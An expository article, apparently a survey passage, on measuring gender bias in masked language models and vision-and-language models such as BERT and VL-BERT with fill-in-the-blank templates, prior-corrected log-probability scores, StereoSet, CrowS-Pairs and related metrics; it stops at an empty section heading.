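# Measuring gender bias in vision-and-language models with fill-in-the-blank templates

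## The models and the quantity being measured

Vision-and-language models are neural networks that process images and text together. Developers use them, for example, to answer questions about photographs or to find the picture that fits a caption. From large collections of captioned images, the models learn which objects tend to appear with which people, such as purses with women and briefcases with men. Researchers who study gender bias try to determine how strong these associations are in a trained model and whether they come from the text or the image.

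One way to measure gender bias in a model is a fill-in-the-blank test. The tester gives the model a sentence with a word missing and records how probable the model rates each candidate word, then replaces "man" with "woman" in the sentence and records the probabilities again. The test was first used on text-only models, and *Worst of Both Worlds* (Srinivasan and Bisk, 2021) extended it to a model that also takes an image. It requires a model that was trained by filling in missing words.

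### Predicting a hidden word

A masked language model learns to predict hidden words from all the words around them. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known one, BERT. They took the idea from the cloze test, in which a person fills in gaps in a passage.

Take the sentence "The man is drinking [MASK]." Software first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (30,000 entries in BERT). The gap is a token too, and [MASK] marks its position. Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates every vector by attention: each token takes in a weighted mixture of the others, to its left and to its right, with larger weights for tokens whose vectors match its own more closely. After the last layer, the vector at the [MASK] position goes into the mask head, the output layer that gives every vocabulary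 entry a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z(w) is the score of word w, then

p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)),

where the sum runs over every entry v in the vocabulary. The probabilities are all positive and add up to one.

A fall in one word's probability may only mean that another word's score has risen, because softmax makes the probabilities of all the words add up to 1. Suppose the vocabulary held only three words, and the mask head gave "beer" a score of 2, "wine" 1 and "milk" 0. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If changing "man" to "woman" only raised the score of "wine" to 3, the probability of "wine" would rise to 0.71 and that of "beer" would fall to 0.26.

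BERT's developers trained it on English Wikipedia and a corpus of books, about 3.3 billion words in all. They picked 15% of the tokens at random for prediction, of which they replaced 80% with [MASK], swapped 10% for a random token and left 10% unchanged. They then adjusted the network to make the original tokens more probable. A fill-in-the-blank test therefore gives the model the same task it was trained on, with no further training. However, the mask head scores vocabulary entries, and BERT's tokenizer splits a word like "giraffe" into three of them, so such a word has no single probability at a single gap.

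### How VL-BERT adds the image

*VL-BERT* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) keeps this design, starts from BERT's trained weights, and adds input elements for the image. An object detector, a separate network that draws boxes around things and names them, selects between 10 and 100 regions of the image. Each region becomes one element, and these elements follow the caption's tokens in a single sequence. Each element contains a vector describing what is in the box, along with the box's coordinates. Since regions have no natural order, the model assigns them all the same position in the sequence.

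Each position can attend to every other position in the sequence. For "The person is drinking [MASK]", the vector at the masked position can draw on the word "person", a box around a glass and a box around a face, all in the same layer. VL-BERT attaches a feature of the whole image to every word token, including the masked one. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020), a comparison of five such models, also notes this peculiarity. Deleting the region around a person therefore does not fully remove that person from the input, because the whole-image feature still covers the entire photograph.

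Su and colleagues trained VL-BERT on two tasks at once. The first was BERT's task of predicting masked words, with the picture as extra evidence. In their example, "kitten drinking from [MASK]", the missing word could be a bowl, a spoon or a bottle, and the image shows which one is right. For the second task, they blanked the pixels of 15% of the image regions and trained the model to predict each blanked region's category from the caption and the rest of the picture.

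The correct answers for that second task came from the detector rather than from people. The detector's initial weights came from training on Visual Genome, a collection of 108,000 labelled images. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (2017) describes this training, which used 1,600 object classes and did not merge overlapping ones. *Visual Genome* (2016) reports that "man" is among the most common object labels in the collection, with 24,000 occurrences, against 17,000 for "person" and 11,000 for "woman". Labels this frequent were very probably among the detector's classes. If so, VL-BERT spent part of its training predicting "man" or "woman" for a blanked-out figure from its surroundings, and "man" was the correct answer more often.

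Two more facts about VL-BERT's training matter for later tests. Half of the examples were plain text from books and Wikipedia, with one learned vector in place of the missing image feature, so the model was trained to handle text without a picture. It had little training on captions that contradict their pictures, because the only mismatches were errors in its web-collected captions. Most models of this family also trained on deliberately mismatched pairs to learn whether a caption fits an image, but Su and colleagues left that task out after finding that it lowered accuracy on all three of their benchmarks.

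### Single-stream and dual-stream models

VL-BERT is a single-stream model, in which words and image elements form one sequence and one encoder processes the whole sequence from the first layer. VisualBERT (Li, Yatskar and colleagues, 2019), which is built on BERT in much the same way, and ViLT (Kim, Son and Kim, 2021) are also single-stream models.

Dual-stream models process the caption and the image separately before combining them. In *LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019), the caption passes through nine layers of its own and the image regions through five. Five cross-modality layers follow, in which words attend to regions and regions to words. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* describes the attention weights of a single-stream layer as a square table with four blocks: words to words, words to regions, regions to words, and regions to regions. A single-stream layer computes all four together,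 while a dual-stream model computes them in separate steps, so its attention is a restricted version of the single-stream kind.

Papers use the term "dual-stream" in different ways. *Vision-Language Intelligence* (2022), a survey, distinguishes single-stream from dual-stream models by how early they fuse image and text, and by that criterion ALBEF and FLAVA are both dual-stream. ALBEF, introduced in *Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021), encodes image and text separately and then lets the text attend to the image. FLAVA, introduced in *FLAVA* (Singh, Hu and colleagues, 2021), also has separate encoders, but it joins their outputs into one sequence for a final encoder, which looks rather like a single-stream model. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2023) instead uses "dual-stream" for models such as CLIP, which encode image and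 text separately and only compare the results. CLIP was not trained on masked words, so the fill-in-the-blank test does not apply to it.

The models also differ in how they represent images. VL-BERT, VisualBERT and LXMERT use regions found by an object detector, while ViLT, ALBEF and FLAVA divide the image into a grid of small square patches and need no detector. Regions are convenient for testing because a person or a purse may correspond to a single region, which the tester can remove. But the result then depends on the detector, because an object it misses never becomes a region. Patches avoid this problem, but a person covers many of them, and some are half background.

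| Model | Words and image meet | Image elements | Starting weights | Hidden in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-BERT (2019) | from the first layer | regions | BERT | words, regions |
| VisualBERT (2019) | from the first layer | regions | BERT | words |
| ViLT (2021) | from the first layer | patches | an image classifier | words |
| LXMERT (2019) | after separate encoders | regions | none | words, regions |
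| ALBEF (2021) | after separate encoders | patches | BERT for text, an image model for images | words |
| FLAVA (2021) | after separate encoders | patches | own text and image encoders, trained separately first | words, patches |

How to interpret a comparison with a text-only model depends on the starting weights. VL-BERT starts from BERT's weights, so a difference between the two reflects the additional training. ViLT and LXMERT do not, so their differences from BERT cannot be interpreted this way. Tan and Bansal found that loading BERT's weights into LXMERT harmed training, and explained that BERT already predicts words fairly well without any link to the image. When the caption alone is enough to fill a gap, training does little to make a model use the picture.

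It is harder to say whether the choice between single-stream and dual-stream designs affects gender associations. The choice seems to matter little on ordinary tasks. Su and colleagues reported that their single-stream design beat dual-stream ones, but *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* retrained five models under the same conditions and found the two families equally good. It also found that results varied enough with the random starting weights to warn against claims based on a single training run. Those experiments measured task accuracy, but there is no obvious reason why gender scores should be steadier, and a tester who downloads one released set of weights has only one run.

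### What a gender association is

In these tests, a word has a gender association if the model gives it a different probability in the gap when the person is a man than when the person is a woman, with the rest of the input kept as constant as possible. In the invented example, "beer" is associated with men because its probability is 0.67 for a man and 0.26 for a woman.

This measurement gives the model the gender and hides the object. Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) did the reverse with LXMERT and ALBEF in *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*. They hid the gendered words, turning "A woman walking her dog" into "A [MASK] walking [MASK] dog", and recorded the gender of the model's most probable word. The two methods can give quite different results. A model might give "woman" a probability close to 1 when the caption mentions a purse,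 but give "purse" a low probability when the caption mentions a woman, since women carry many other things.

An association in a model differs from a statistical regularity, which is a fact about a dataset or the world. Captions may mention purses with women more often than with men, and a model may reproduce, exaggerate or understate that ratio. Cabello and colleagues measured exaggeration with a score that is zero when the model's predictions are as skewed as the data, and they point out that predictions with a score of zero can still be biased. The data may also differ from the world. Lee and colleagues describe image search results for occupations that overstate real gender ratios, and a photograph of a woman with a surfboard whom some annotators described as a man.

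An association in a model differs from a stereotype, which is a belief that people hold about a group. Establishing a stereotype means asking people, as Srinivasan and Bisk did with a panel of ten. A model could associate men with umbrellas even if nobody held that belief. An association also differs from harm, which has to happen to somebody. Lee and colleagues separate allocational harm, where a system distributes opportunities or resources unequally, from representational harm, where it portrays a group unfavourably or fails to recognise it. A probability in a test sentence causes neither until a product shows people the model's output or acts on it. Calling an association a bias adds a judgement that it is undesirable, which cannot come from the number alone.

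Nearly all of these tests use two categories, male and female, partly because English has convenient word pairs for them. This simplification leaves out people who are neither. Cabello and colleagues, however, add a neutral category for words like "person".

Images pose a further difficulty because a photograph shows how someone looks, not how they identify. In *VisoGender*, Hall, Abrantes and colleagues (2023) therefore refer to gender presentation as annotators perceive it, and *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities* (2023) sorts its images by "perceived gender". Cabello and colleagues note that for COCO, a widely used set of captioned photographs, labels taken from the captions agree with labels from annotators on only 66.3% of images. Their caption labels include the neutral category, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that the same person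 was labelled a man in one set and a woman in the other.

### Old models, exact numbers

Vision-and-language encoders of this kind date from 2019 to 2022, and generative models, which write text one token after another, have since replaced them for most uses. In *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025), FLAVA is the only model trained by masking, and the other two that take images, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, are generative. Results from the older encoders are weak evidence about the gender associations of a current system.

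The test is still worth understanding because it measures the quantity directly. One pass through the network gives the exact probability of every vocabulary entry at a known position, so the tester does not need to sample or interpret a written answer. The tester can also change the caption and the photograph separately, either by replacing "man" with "woman" and keeping the photograph, or by keeping "person" in the caption and changing the photograph. Lee and colleagues observe that changing the word is easier, because a new photograph usually brings a new background. Once attention has mixed the two inputs, the tester still knows which one changed, but not which parts of the resulting vector came from the caption and which from the photograph.

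## Scoring a template in a text-only model

The scoring is easiest to follow in a text-only model, where only the sentence can carry gender. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues devised it for BERT in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019), and Srinivasan and Bisk later adapted it to images. The original test leaves the occupation visible and puts the gap where "he" or "she" would go, the reverse of the "beer" example.

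### Subtracting a general lean towards "he"

To test whether BERT associates programming with men, we could give it "[MASK] is a programmer" and compare the probabilities of "he" and "she". But "he" may be more probable whatever the occupation, because it is a more common word. In *Unmasking the Mask*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) ranked eight gendered words by their frequency in Wikipedia articles and books, the kind of text BERT learned from, and found that "he" came first and "she" fourth.

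Kurita and colleagues therefore compare each probability with one from a sentence that leaves the occupation out:

1. Write a template with a slot for a gendered word and a slot for the word of interest, such as "[TARGET] is a [ATTRIBUTE]".
2. Put [MASK] in the first slot and "programmer" in the second, and read the probability of "he" in the gap.
3. Mask "programmer" as well, which gives "[MASK] is a [MASK]", and read the probability of "he" in the first gap. This is the prior probability.
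4. Divide the probability from step 2 by the prior and take the logarithm.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for "she", and subtract the result from the score for "he".

Kurita and colleagues call the gendered word the target and "programmer" the attribute. Srinivasan and Bisk call a word like "programmer" the entity. If g is the gendered word and E the entity, the score in step 4 is

ln [ p(g | E) / p(g) ],

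where p(g | E) is the probability of the gendered word with the entity visible and p(g) its probability with the entity masked.

In an invented example, a model gives "he" a probability of 0.60 and "she" 0.10 for "[MASK] is a programmer". For "[MASK] is a [MASK]", it gives "he" 0.30 and "she" 0.10. The raw gap is ln(0.60/0.10) = 1.79. With the correction, "he" scores ln(0.60/0.30) = 0.69, because "programmer" doubles its probability, and "she" scores ln(0.10/0.10) = 0, because its probability doesn't change. The corrected gap is therefore 0.69. The other 1.10 is ln(0.30/0.10), the model's bias towards "he" when no occupation is given.

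The correction can also reverse the result. If another occupation gave "he" a probability of 0.40 and "she" 0.20, the raw gap would still favour "he" by 0.69. But the occupation would have doubled the probability of "she" and raised that of "he" by only a third, so the corrected gap would be −0.41, a female association. Kurita and colleagues subtract the score for "she" from the score for "he", so a positive result indicates a male association. Srinivasan and Bisk subtract male from female, so "programmer" would score −0.69 under their convention.

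*Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) shows that training on masked words teaches a model the distribution of each hidden word averaged over the other hidden words. The prior for "he" is therefore an average over every word the model expects in the second gap, from "doctor" to "liar", weighted by probability, and not over occupations alone. The input is also unusual for BERT, because "[MASK] is a [MASK]" hides half of its words, while BERT's training selected only 15% of tokens for prediction.

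### What the score found in BERT

Before BERT, researchers usually measured such associations with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues published in 2017. A word embedding is the vector that represents a word in a model, and WEAT measures how similar the embeddings of two groups of words are to two other groups. It imitates the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which times people as they pair concepts. Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, give the formulas. For male names X, female names Y, career words A and family words B, each name w gets a score

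s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B,

where cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors. The effect size is

d = [ mean of s over X − mean of s over Y ] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together.

To test significance, WEAT reshuffles the names between X and Y many times and counts how often chance alone gives a larger difference.

Kurita and colleagues kept this form but replaced the cosine scores with their own. Each career or family word gets a corrected gap between male and female words, and the effect size compares the career words' average gap with the family words'. They ran both methods on BERT with five sets of words from the original WEAT study:

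| Comparison | WEAT effect size | Log-probability effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant words | 0.669 | 0.874 |
| European American and African American, pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.003 | 0.886 |
| Male and female, career and family | 0.505 | 1.126 |
| Male and female, maths and arts | 0.676 | 0.850 |
| Male and female, science and arts | 0.882 | 0.957 |

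On BERT, all five log-probability results were significant at the 0.01 level, but none of the WEAT results were. On GloVe, an older model with one fixed vector per word, WEAT found a significant career/family effect of 1.814. So either BERT's associations were weaker or, as Kurita and colleagues argue, cosine similarity was a poor way to detect them.

The table's comparison is imperfect because the two methods used different words. WEAT used the original lists, minus any words missing from BERT's vocabulary. For the log-probability score, Kurita and colleagues replaced the lists with a few common words such as "he", "she", "boys" and "girls", because many of the original words made the templates ungrammatical. Some of the improvement may come from the better words rather than the scoring method.

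These effect sizes also do not test the prior correction. The prior for "he" in "[MASK] likes [MASK]" is the same whether the hidden word was "salary" or "wedding". Correcting for the prior therefore shifts every word's gap by the same amount. That shift cancels when the career average is subtracted from the family average, and it leaves the standard deviation unchanged. As long as every word goes through the same templates, the raw gaps would have given the same five effect sizes.

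Husse and Spitz tried to reproduce the results, with mixed success. Following a comment in the original code, they turned the career and family words into adjectives where they could and removed the rest. The career/family effect was then 0.54, which was not significant. With the full word lists it was 1.00, close to the original. They concluded that the score is unstable when the word lists change. They also found that very rare words could make the score impossible to compute, because their probabilities were too small for the computer to represent.

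The prior does matter when the result depends on the sign of the gap. Kurita and colleagues took job titles from the 1,000 best-paid records in a salary dataset from Montgomery County, Maryland, and found that 88.5% were more strongly associated with "he" than with "she". Most of that 88.5% probably has little to do with jobs, although it is often read as a finding about prestigious ones. The same test gave 80.0% for positive character traits, 78.9% for negative traits and 84.0% for technology skills, which suggests that correcting for the prior did not remove all of BERT's general lean towards "he". The difference of eight to ten points between job titles and traits is better evidence about jobs.

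Kurita and colleagues also tested whether gender bias in BERT affects a task where a system decides which of two people a pronoun refers to, or whether it refers to neither. They trained a small classifier on BERT's vectors, using 1,000 male and 1,000 female pronouns. The correct answer was "neither" for 10.3% of the male pronouns and 9.8% of the female ones. The classifier gave "neither" an average probability of 11.5% for male pronouns and 13.9% for female ones, a significant difference.

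They then scored how strongly each text's topics leaned male, using the template "[TARGET] are interested in [ATTRIBUTE]" with "men" and "women" as targets. The more male the topics, the higher the probability that the classifier linked a female pronoun to neither person, with a rank correlation of 0.207. They call the two "highly correlated" in their introduction, which is too strong because a correlation of 0.207 accounts for about 4% of the variation in the ranks. The correlation is also only with predictions of "neither", which are sometimes correct, rather than with errors in general.

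### Predicting the gendered word or predicting the entity

Kurita and colleagues predict the gendered word, whereas the "beer" example predicted the entity. Predicting the entity "programmer" would mean reading its probability in "he is a [MASK]". The two approaches are easy to confuse. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) describes the Kurita test the other way round, as predicting the attribute ("programmer") from the target (the gendered word).

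Bayes' rule connects them. The probability that "he" and "programmer" both fill the template can be worked out in either order:

p(g | E) × p(E) = p(E | g) × p(g).

Dividing both sides by p(g) × p(E) and taking logarithms gives

ln [ p(g | E) / p(g) ] = ln [ p(E | g) / p(E) ].

The left side is the score from step 4. The right side is the association score S(E,g) of the image studies, the log of the entity's probability given a gendered word, divided by its probability under a baseline. Here the baseline is the sentence with both words masked. Subtracting the score for "she" from the score for "he" cancels p(E) on the right:

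ln [ p(he | E) / p(he) ] − ln [ p(she | E) / p(she) ] = ln p(E | he) − ln p(E | she).

So a tester needs the prior only when hiding the gendered word. When the entity is hidden instead, the tester can compare its probability with "he" and with "she" directly. In the invented example, suppose "programmer" has a probability of 0.001 in "[MASK] is a [MASK]". By Bayes' rule, its probability is then 0.002 in "he is a [MASK]" and 0.001 in "she is a [MASK]", and the log of the ratio of these two probabilities is again 0.69.

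This holds only if all the model's probabilities fit one joint distribution, which masked training doesn't guarantee. Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, explain why by counting the free numbers in each. For a sequence of L tokens and a vocabulary of V words, V^L − 1 numbers determine the joint distribution. A masked model that fills one gap at a time can output L × (V^L − V^(L−1)) free numbers. With two positions and two words, the model can output four free numbers, but three are enough to determine the joint distribution, so the fourth can contradict the others.

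They measured the contradictions in RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, with 7,431 sets of word pairs. Each set crossed two words in one position with two in the next, as in "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs". A gender comparison would put "he" and "she" in one position and two occupations in the other. Both directions of prediction should give the same estimate of how much more one occupation leans male than the other. Across the sets tested, RoBERTa's two directions differed by about 0.8 in log-probability on average, a factor of more than two, which is larger than the whole corrected gap in the "programmer" example.

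Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024), in *CONTESTS*, tested seven masked models on a simpler identity, that two neighbouring words should get the same joint probability whichever one the model fills in first. The discrepancy they measured is exactly the difference between the two sides of the Bayes equation above. All seven models failed the test. The discrepancies varied widely, but the median was close to zero, so the average over a long list of entities may be similar in both directions even when the score of a single word is not. Neither study used gender templates, but Wagner and colleagues found larger and more variable discrepancies in artificial sentences with a fixed context, which resemble templates more than news text does.

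Predicting the pronoun lets a tester use an entity of any length, such as "software engineer", because "he" and "she" are common single tokens. Predicting the entity means comparing much smaller probabilities, and the entity should be a single token.

Studies with images still mostly have the model predict the entity, such as "purse", because a photograph usually shows the person's gender. If the picture shows a woman and the caption reads "[MASK] is carrying a purse", a high probability for "she" may only mean that the model has recognised a woman. Masking "purse" instead lets the tester set the gender in the caption or the picture and measure how each affects the probability of that word.

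### Scoring whole sentences

Kurita and colleagues used short, artificial sentences, and a template's wording can change the score. Two datasets published in 2020 replaced templates with sentences written by crowdworkers. Their scoring formulas, the main alternatives to the corrected log ratio, each compare two sentences that differ in a few words. Below, M stands for the words that differ and U for the words the sentences share.

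StereoSet gives a model a sentence about a group with a gap and three ways to fill it. One example is "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with "soft" as the stereotype, "determined" as the anti-stereotype and "fish" as an unrelated word. The score of each filling is its average log-probability,

(1 / |M|) × Σ ln p(w | U), summed over the tokens w in M.

Taking the average keeps a word of several tokens from losing merely because it has more of them. The stereotype score, ss, is the percentage of cases in which the stereotype beats the anti-stereotype, so 50 is the ideal. A model that picks at random would also get 50, and the unrelated word is there to catch it. A second percentage, lms, records how often a meaningful word beats the unrelated one, and Nadeem and colleagues combine the two as

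icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50.

A perfect model gets 100, a random one gets 50, and one that always picks the stereotype gets 0.

The formula does not correct for word frequency. If "soft" is a more common word than "determined", it may score higher for that reason alone. The formula also compares words within only one gender, so a model that rates "soft" above "determined" for both boys and girls would still count as stereotyping girls. The corrected log ratio avoids both problems because it keeps the entity fixed and changes the gender.

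Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, designed their score around the frequency problem. Their sentences differ in the words that identify the group, as in "John ran into his old football friend" and "Shaniqua ran into her old football friend". They never mask those words, since "John" might be more probable than "Shaniqua" only because it is more common. They mask the shared words one at a time and add up the log-probabilities:

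score = Σ ln p(u | U without u, M), summed over the tokens u in U.

This score again uses the second half of Bayes' rule, since the group is visible and the model predicts everything else. The sum adapts the pseudo-log-likelihood, which *Masked Language Model Scoring* (Salazar, Liang and colleagues, 2019) used to rank candidate transcripts and translations. It is "pseudo" because the terms overlap, so their sum is not the log-probability of the sentence. For example, the model uses "friend" to predict "football" and also uses "football" to predict "friend".

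The final CrowS-Pairs number is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotypical sentence scores higher. On the 262 pairs about gender, BERT got 58.0 and RoBERTa 57.3. With that many pairs, a model with no preference would score six or more points away from 50 only about one time in twenty, so both results probably reflect a real preference. The difference between the two models is far too small to be meaningful. The percentage also counts a slight preference the same as a strong one. *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (Strazda and Spanakis, 2025) applied the same score to a revised English version of the dataset and reported 60.2 for BERT and 57.5 for RoBERTa on gender.

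Words that span several tokens also cause problems. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and when only one piece is masked, the other two make it easy to predict. Kauf and Ivanova (2023) showed in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* that this makes rare words look far too probable. They instead mask the piece being predicted together with any later pieces of the same word. In CrowS-Pairs, the scored words appear in both sentences, so much of the inflation should cancel. But if a piece is nearly certain whoever the sentence is about, its probability can hardly reflect an association, so the score probably misses some of the associations such words would show.

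Kaneko and Bollegala went further and removed the masks. Masking a word takes away information that the model would normally have, they argue, and it changes the context from one prediction to the next. Their All Unmasked Likelihood (AUL) gives the model the complete sentence S and averages the log-probability that the mask head assigns to each word at its own position:

AUL = (1 / |S|) × Σ ln p(w | S), summed over all tokens w in S.

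A variant of AUL weights each token by the attention it receives, so that articles and prepositions count for less. One argument for AUL is its accuracy, which was 92.2%. With StereoSet's method, BERT's top prediction matched one of the two candidate words in only 2.2% of cases. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a sentence such as "The chess player was ___" has hundreds of reasonable endings, so a low hit rate is little evidence that the ratio of two probabilities is uninformative.

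The choice of formula makes a large difference to the results. Kaneko and Bollegala scored the gender sentences of both datasets with the original method and with AUL, adding ALBERT, another successor of BERT:

| Model | CrowS-Pairs, original score | CrowS-Pairs, AUL | StereoSet, original score | StereoSet, AUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.6 | 53.1 | 63.1 | 49.8 |
| RoBERTa | 58.4 | 58.0 | 73.3 | 62.8 |
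| ALBERT | 56.1 | 48.5 | 63.5 | 64.3 |

On the StereoSet sentences, the same BERT model has a clear gender bias by one measure and none by the other.

The obvious objection to AUL is that the input contains the words the model has to predict. *Constructing Holistic Measures for Social Biases in Masked Language Models* (Liu and Hou, 2023) raises this objection, although its own measures also leave the input unmasked. RoBERTa recovered 99.5% of the words in CrowS-Pairs under AUL, which looks very much like copying. Kaneko and Bollegala reply that context must play some part, because shuffling the words of each sentence cut the accuracy to 80.8%. They also found that AUL agreed better with people's judgements of which sentence pairs were biased than the original scores did.

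Zalkikar and Chandra (2024), in *Measuring Social Biases in Masked Language Models by Proxy of Prediction Quality*, defend masking by pointing out that these models were trained to fill in masked words. Their own measure masks each word in turn and compares its log-probability with that of the model's top prediction. To compare measures, they retrained models on biased sentences and checked which scores reflected the change. Theirs detected the added bias more reliably than AUL or the CrowS-Pairs score, which both tended to underestimate it.

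## Choosing templates and words

After choosing a scoring formula, a tester must still choose a sentence template, the gender words, a list of entities, a way to score words that span several tokens, and a way to combine the results. Any of these choices can change the score, and some can reverse it.

### The sentence frame

In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) manually reworded 14 templates from earlier bias studies. They changed the tense, switched between active and passive voice, altered punctuation, substituted synonyms or added phrases that did not change the content. A small group of language-processing experts reviewed the rewordings and kept 90 by majority vote.

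They then ran the old and new templates through RoBERTa on four tasks:

- **Sentiment analysis.** A classifier rates sentences such as "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTIONAL STATE]" as positive or negative. Bias is a significant difference between male and female versions.
- **Natural language inference.** A classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. "An accountant bought a car" neither proves nor rules out "A man bought a car", so the right answer is "neutral". Bias is the gap in the probability of "neutral" between female and male versions.
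- **Toxicity detection.** Bias is the sum, over many identity terms, of how far the error rate for each term lies from the overall rate.
- **Masked language modelling.** Bias is the percentage of character traits that lean male under the corrected score of Kurita and colleagues.

| Task | Original templates | Rewordings | Result with originals | Result with rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 7 | 40 | 6 lean male, 1 shows no difference | 13 of 40 change category |
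| Inference | 1 | 3 | −0.037 | 0.007 (81% smaller) |
| Toxicity, missed toxic sentences | 5 | 43 | 1.22 | 2.77 (127% larger) |
| Masked modelling, negative traits | 1 | 4 | 21.1% | 55.3% (162% larger) |

The percentages in the last column make some changes look bigger than they are. The 81% reduction is a change of only a few hundredths in an already small probability gap. The 162% increase is a shift from a strong female lean with the original template to near balance, on average, with the rewordings. A model with no overall lean would score 50%, so the higher score does not mean more bias.

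That average hides very different results for single wordings:

| Wording | Positive traits leaning male | Negative traits leaning male |
|---|---|---|
| "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]" | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| "[TARGET] was [ATTRIBUTE]" | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| "[TARGET] can be described as [ATTRIBUTE]" | 6.1% | 2.7% |

The same model can link most negative traits with men or almost none of them, depending on the verb in the template. But the scores for positive and negative traits move together and never differ by more than five points within a wording. Rewording therefore seems to have caused a shift in the same direction for all the scores, which the prior correction should have removed but did not. The difference between two groups of words in the same template is probably more reliable than the overall level of the scores.

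Changing "is" to "was" in a template changes its meaning. *Exploring the Effects of Negation and Grammatical Tense on Bias Probes* (Touileb, 2022) tested tense separately with 353 occupations. Changing "works as" to "worked as" changed the more probable pronoun for 8% of occupations in BERT and 17% in its larger version, always from "she" to "he". Touileb suggests that past-tense text may reflect older associations between gender and jobs. If so, the change reflects a real pattern in the training text rather than noise, and a test in one tense will capture only part of it. Negation had less effect than it should have. In 24 of 32 combinations of model and template, adding "not" changed the more probable pronoun for fewer than 16% of occupations, so the scores seem to depend more on which words occur together than on what the sentence means.

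Some testers try to avoid the problem with frames that carry almost no meaning, such as "This is the ___". In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) checked whether such frames are interchangeable in BERT. They scored random sets of ten professions in every frame with a variant of WEAT, then correlated the scores between frames. "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" contain the same words, but their scores correlated at −0.07 with one vector for the whole sentence and at 0.47 with the profession's own vector.

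They also compared the probabilities BERT gives to words in the blank of "This is the ___" and "The ___ is a person". The probabilities differed by a factor of about ten on average over the whole vocabulary, but by only about 20% for gendered words.

### Whether the template suits the model

A ratio of two probabilities means little if the model expects neither word. Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, therefore compute what they call the certainty of a template:

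certainty = P(he) + P(she).

In the invented "programmer" example, the probabilities were 0.60 and 0.10, so the certainty is their sum, 0.70, and the model puts most of the probability on the two pronouns. Another template might give 0.006 and 0.001. The ratio is still six to one, but 99.3% of the probability is on other words, perhaps names or nouns. Tang and Jiang treat higher certainty as a sign of a more natural template but set no minimum. When the entity is the hidden word, a tester can adapt the check by adding up the probabilities of all the listed entities, once for each gender.

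### The gender words

The capitalization of the pronouns has to match the model. The usual version of BERT converts text to lower case, while RoBERTa keeps capitals. Tang and Jiang therefore use the probability of "he" in BERT and "He" in RoBERTa when the pronoun starts a sentence. Using "he" for both would measure an unlikely spelling in RoBERTa, and a very low certainty should reveal the mistake.

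Gendered nouns often convey more than gender. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý, 2023) removed 103 of the 250 StereoSet gender items it reviewed because they were not really about gender. Many used words such as "grandma" or "schoolboy" in stereotypes about age.

Two names for the same group can also give different results. In *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages*, BehnamGhader and Milios (2022) tested English, Greek and Persian versions of BERT. The Persian model linked negative adjectives with "Americans" but not with "people from the United States". The researchers attribute this difference to Iranian media, which often use "Americans" to mean the US government. Results for "ladies" and "women" could differ in a similar way.

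In Greek, changing the gender word can also change the form of the adjectives around it. Scoring one fixed word then doesn't work, because the male and female sentences need different forms of that word.

### The entity list and rare words

Longer word lists usually contain rarer words, which can dominate a score. BehnamGhader and Milios measured ethnic bias as the variance of log-probabilities across groups, averaged over adjectives and templates. Replacing a short list of groups with one of more than 100 raised the score for the frame "[group] are [adjective]" from 3.82 to 12.14 in English and from 8.79 to 165.82 in Greek. The models had not changed, so comparing bias between studies with different lists would be meaningless.

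Rare words also make the prior correction unreliable. BehnamGhader and Milios first applied it to group words in sentences such as "[MASK] are rude". Suppose a common word has a prior of 0.01 and a probability of 0.012 in that sentence, for a ratio of 1.2. A rare word might go from 0.00000001 to 0.000001, for a ratio of 100, though its final probability is 12,000 times smaller than the common word's. Models estimate such tiny probabilities poorly, and a small error in the denominator can produce a huge score. In their tests, rare words dominated the scores. They replaced the correction with pseudo-log-likelihood scores for whole sentences, partly because of this problem and partly because of the Greek adjectives.

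"He" and "she" are common words, so their probabilities are less likely to be tiny and unreliable. If the template hides the entity instead, comparing its probability for men and women requires no prior, but for a rare entity the result is still a ratio of two tiny, unreliable numbers.

Word frequency can also produce an apparent stereotype. In StereoSet's gender items, Pikuliak and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between RoBERTa's preference for the stereotypical word and how much more common that word was in books. As a control, they swapped the gender in each sentence. The scores before and after the swap correlated at 0.95, and in 39% of the items that had counted as stereotypical, RoBERTa's preference for the stereotypical word was even stronger after the swap. Most of the score therefore depended little on the gender in the sentence.

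Frequency counts can also be misleading. Tang and Jiang found that "miller" ranks among the 20 most frequent professions in a collection of books if capitals are ignored, because Miller is a common surname.

### Words split into several tokens

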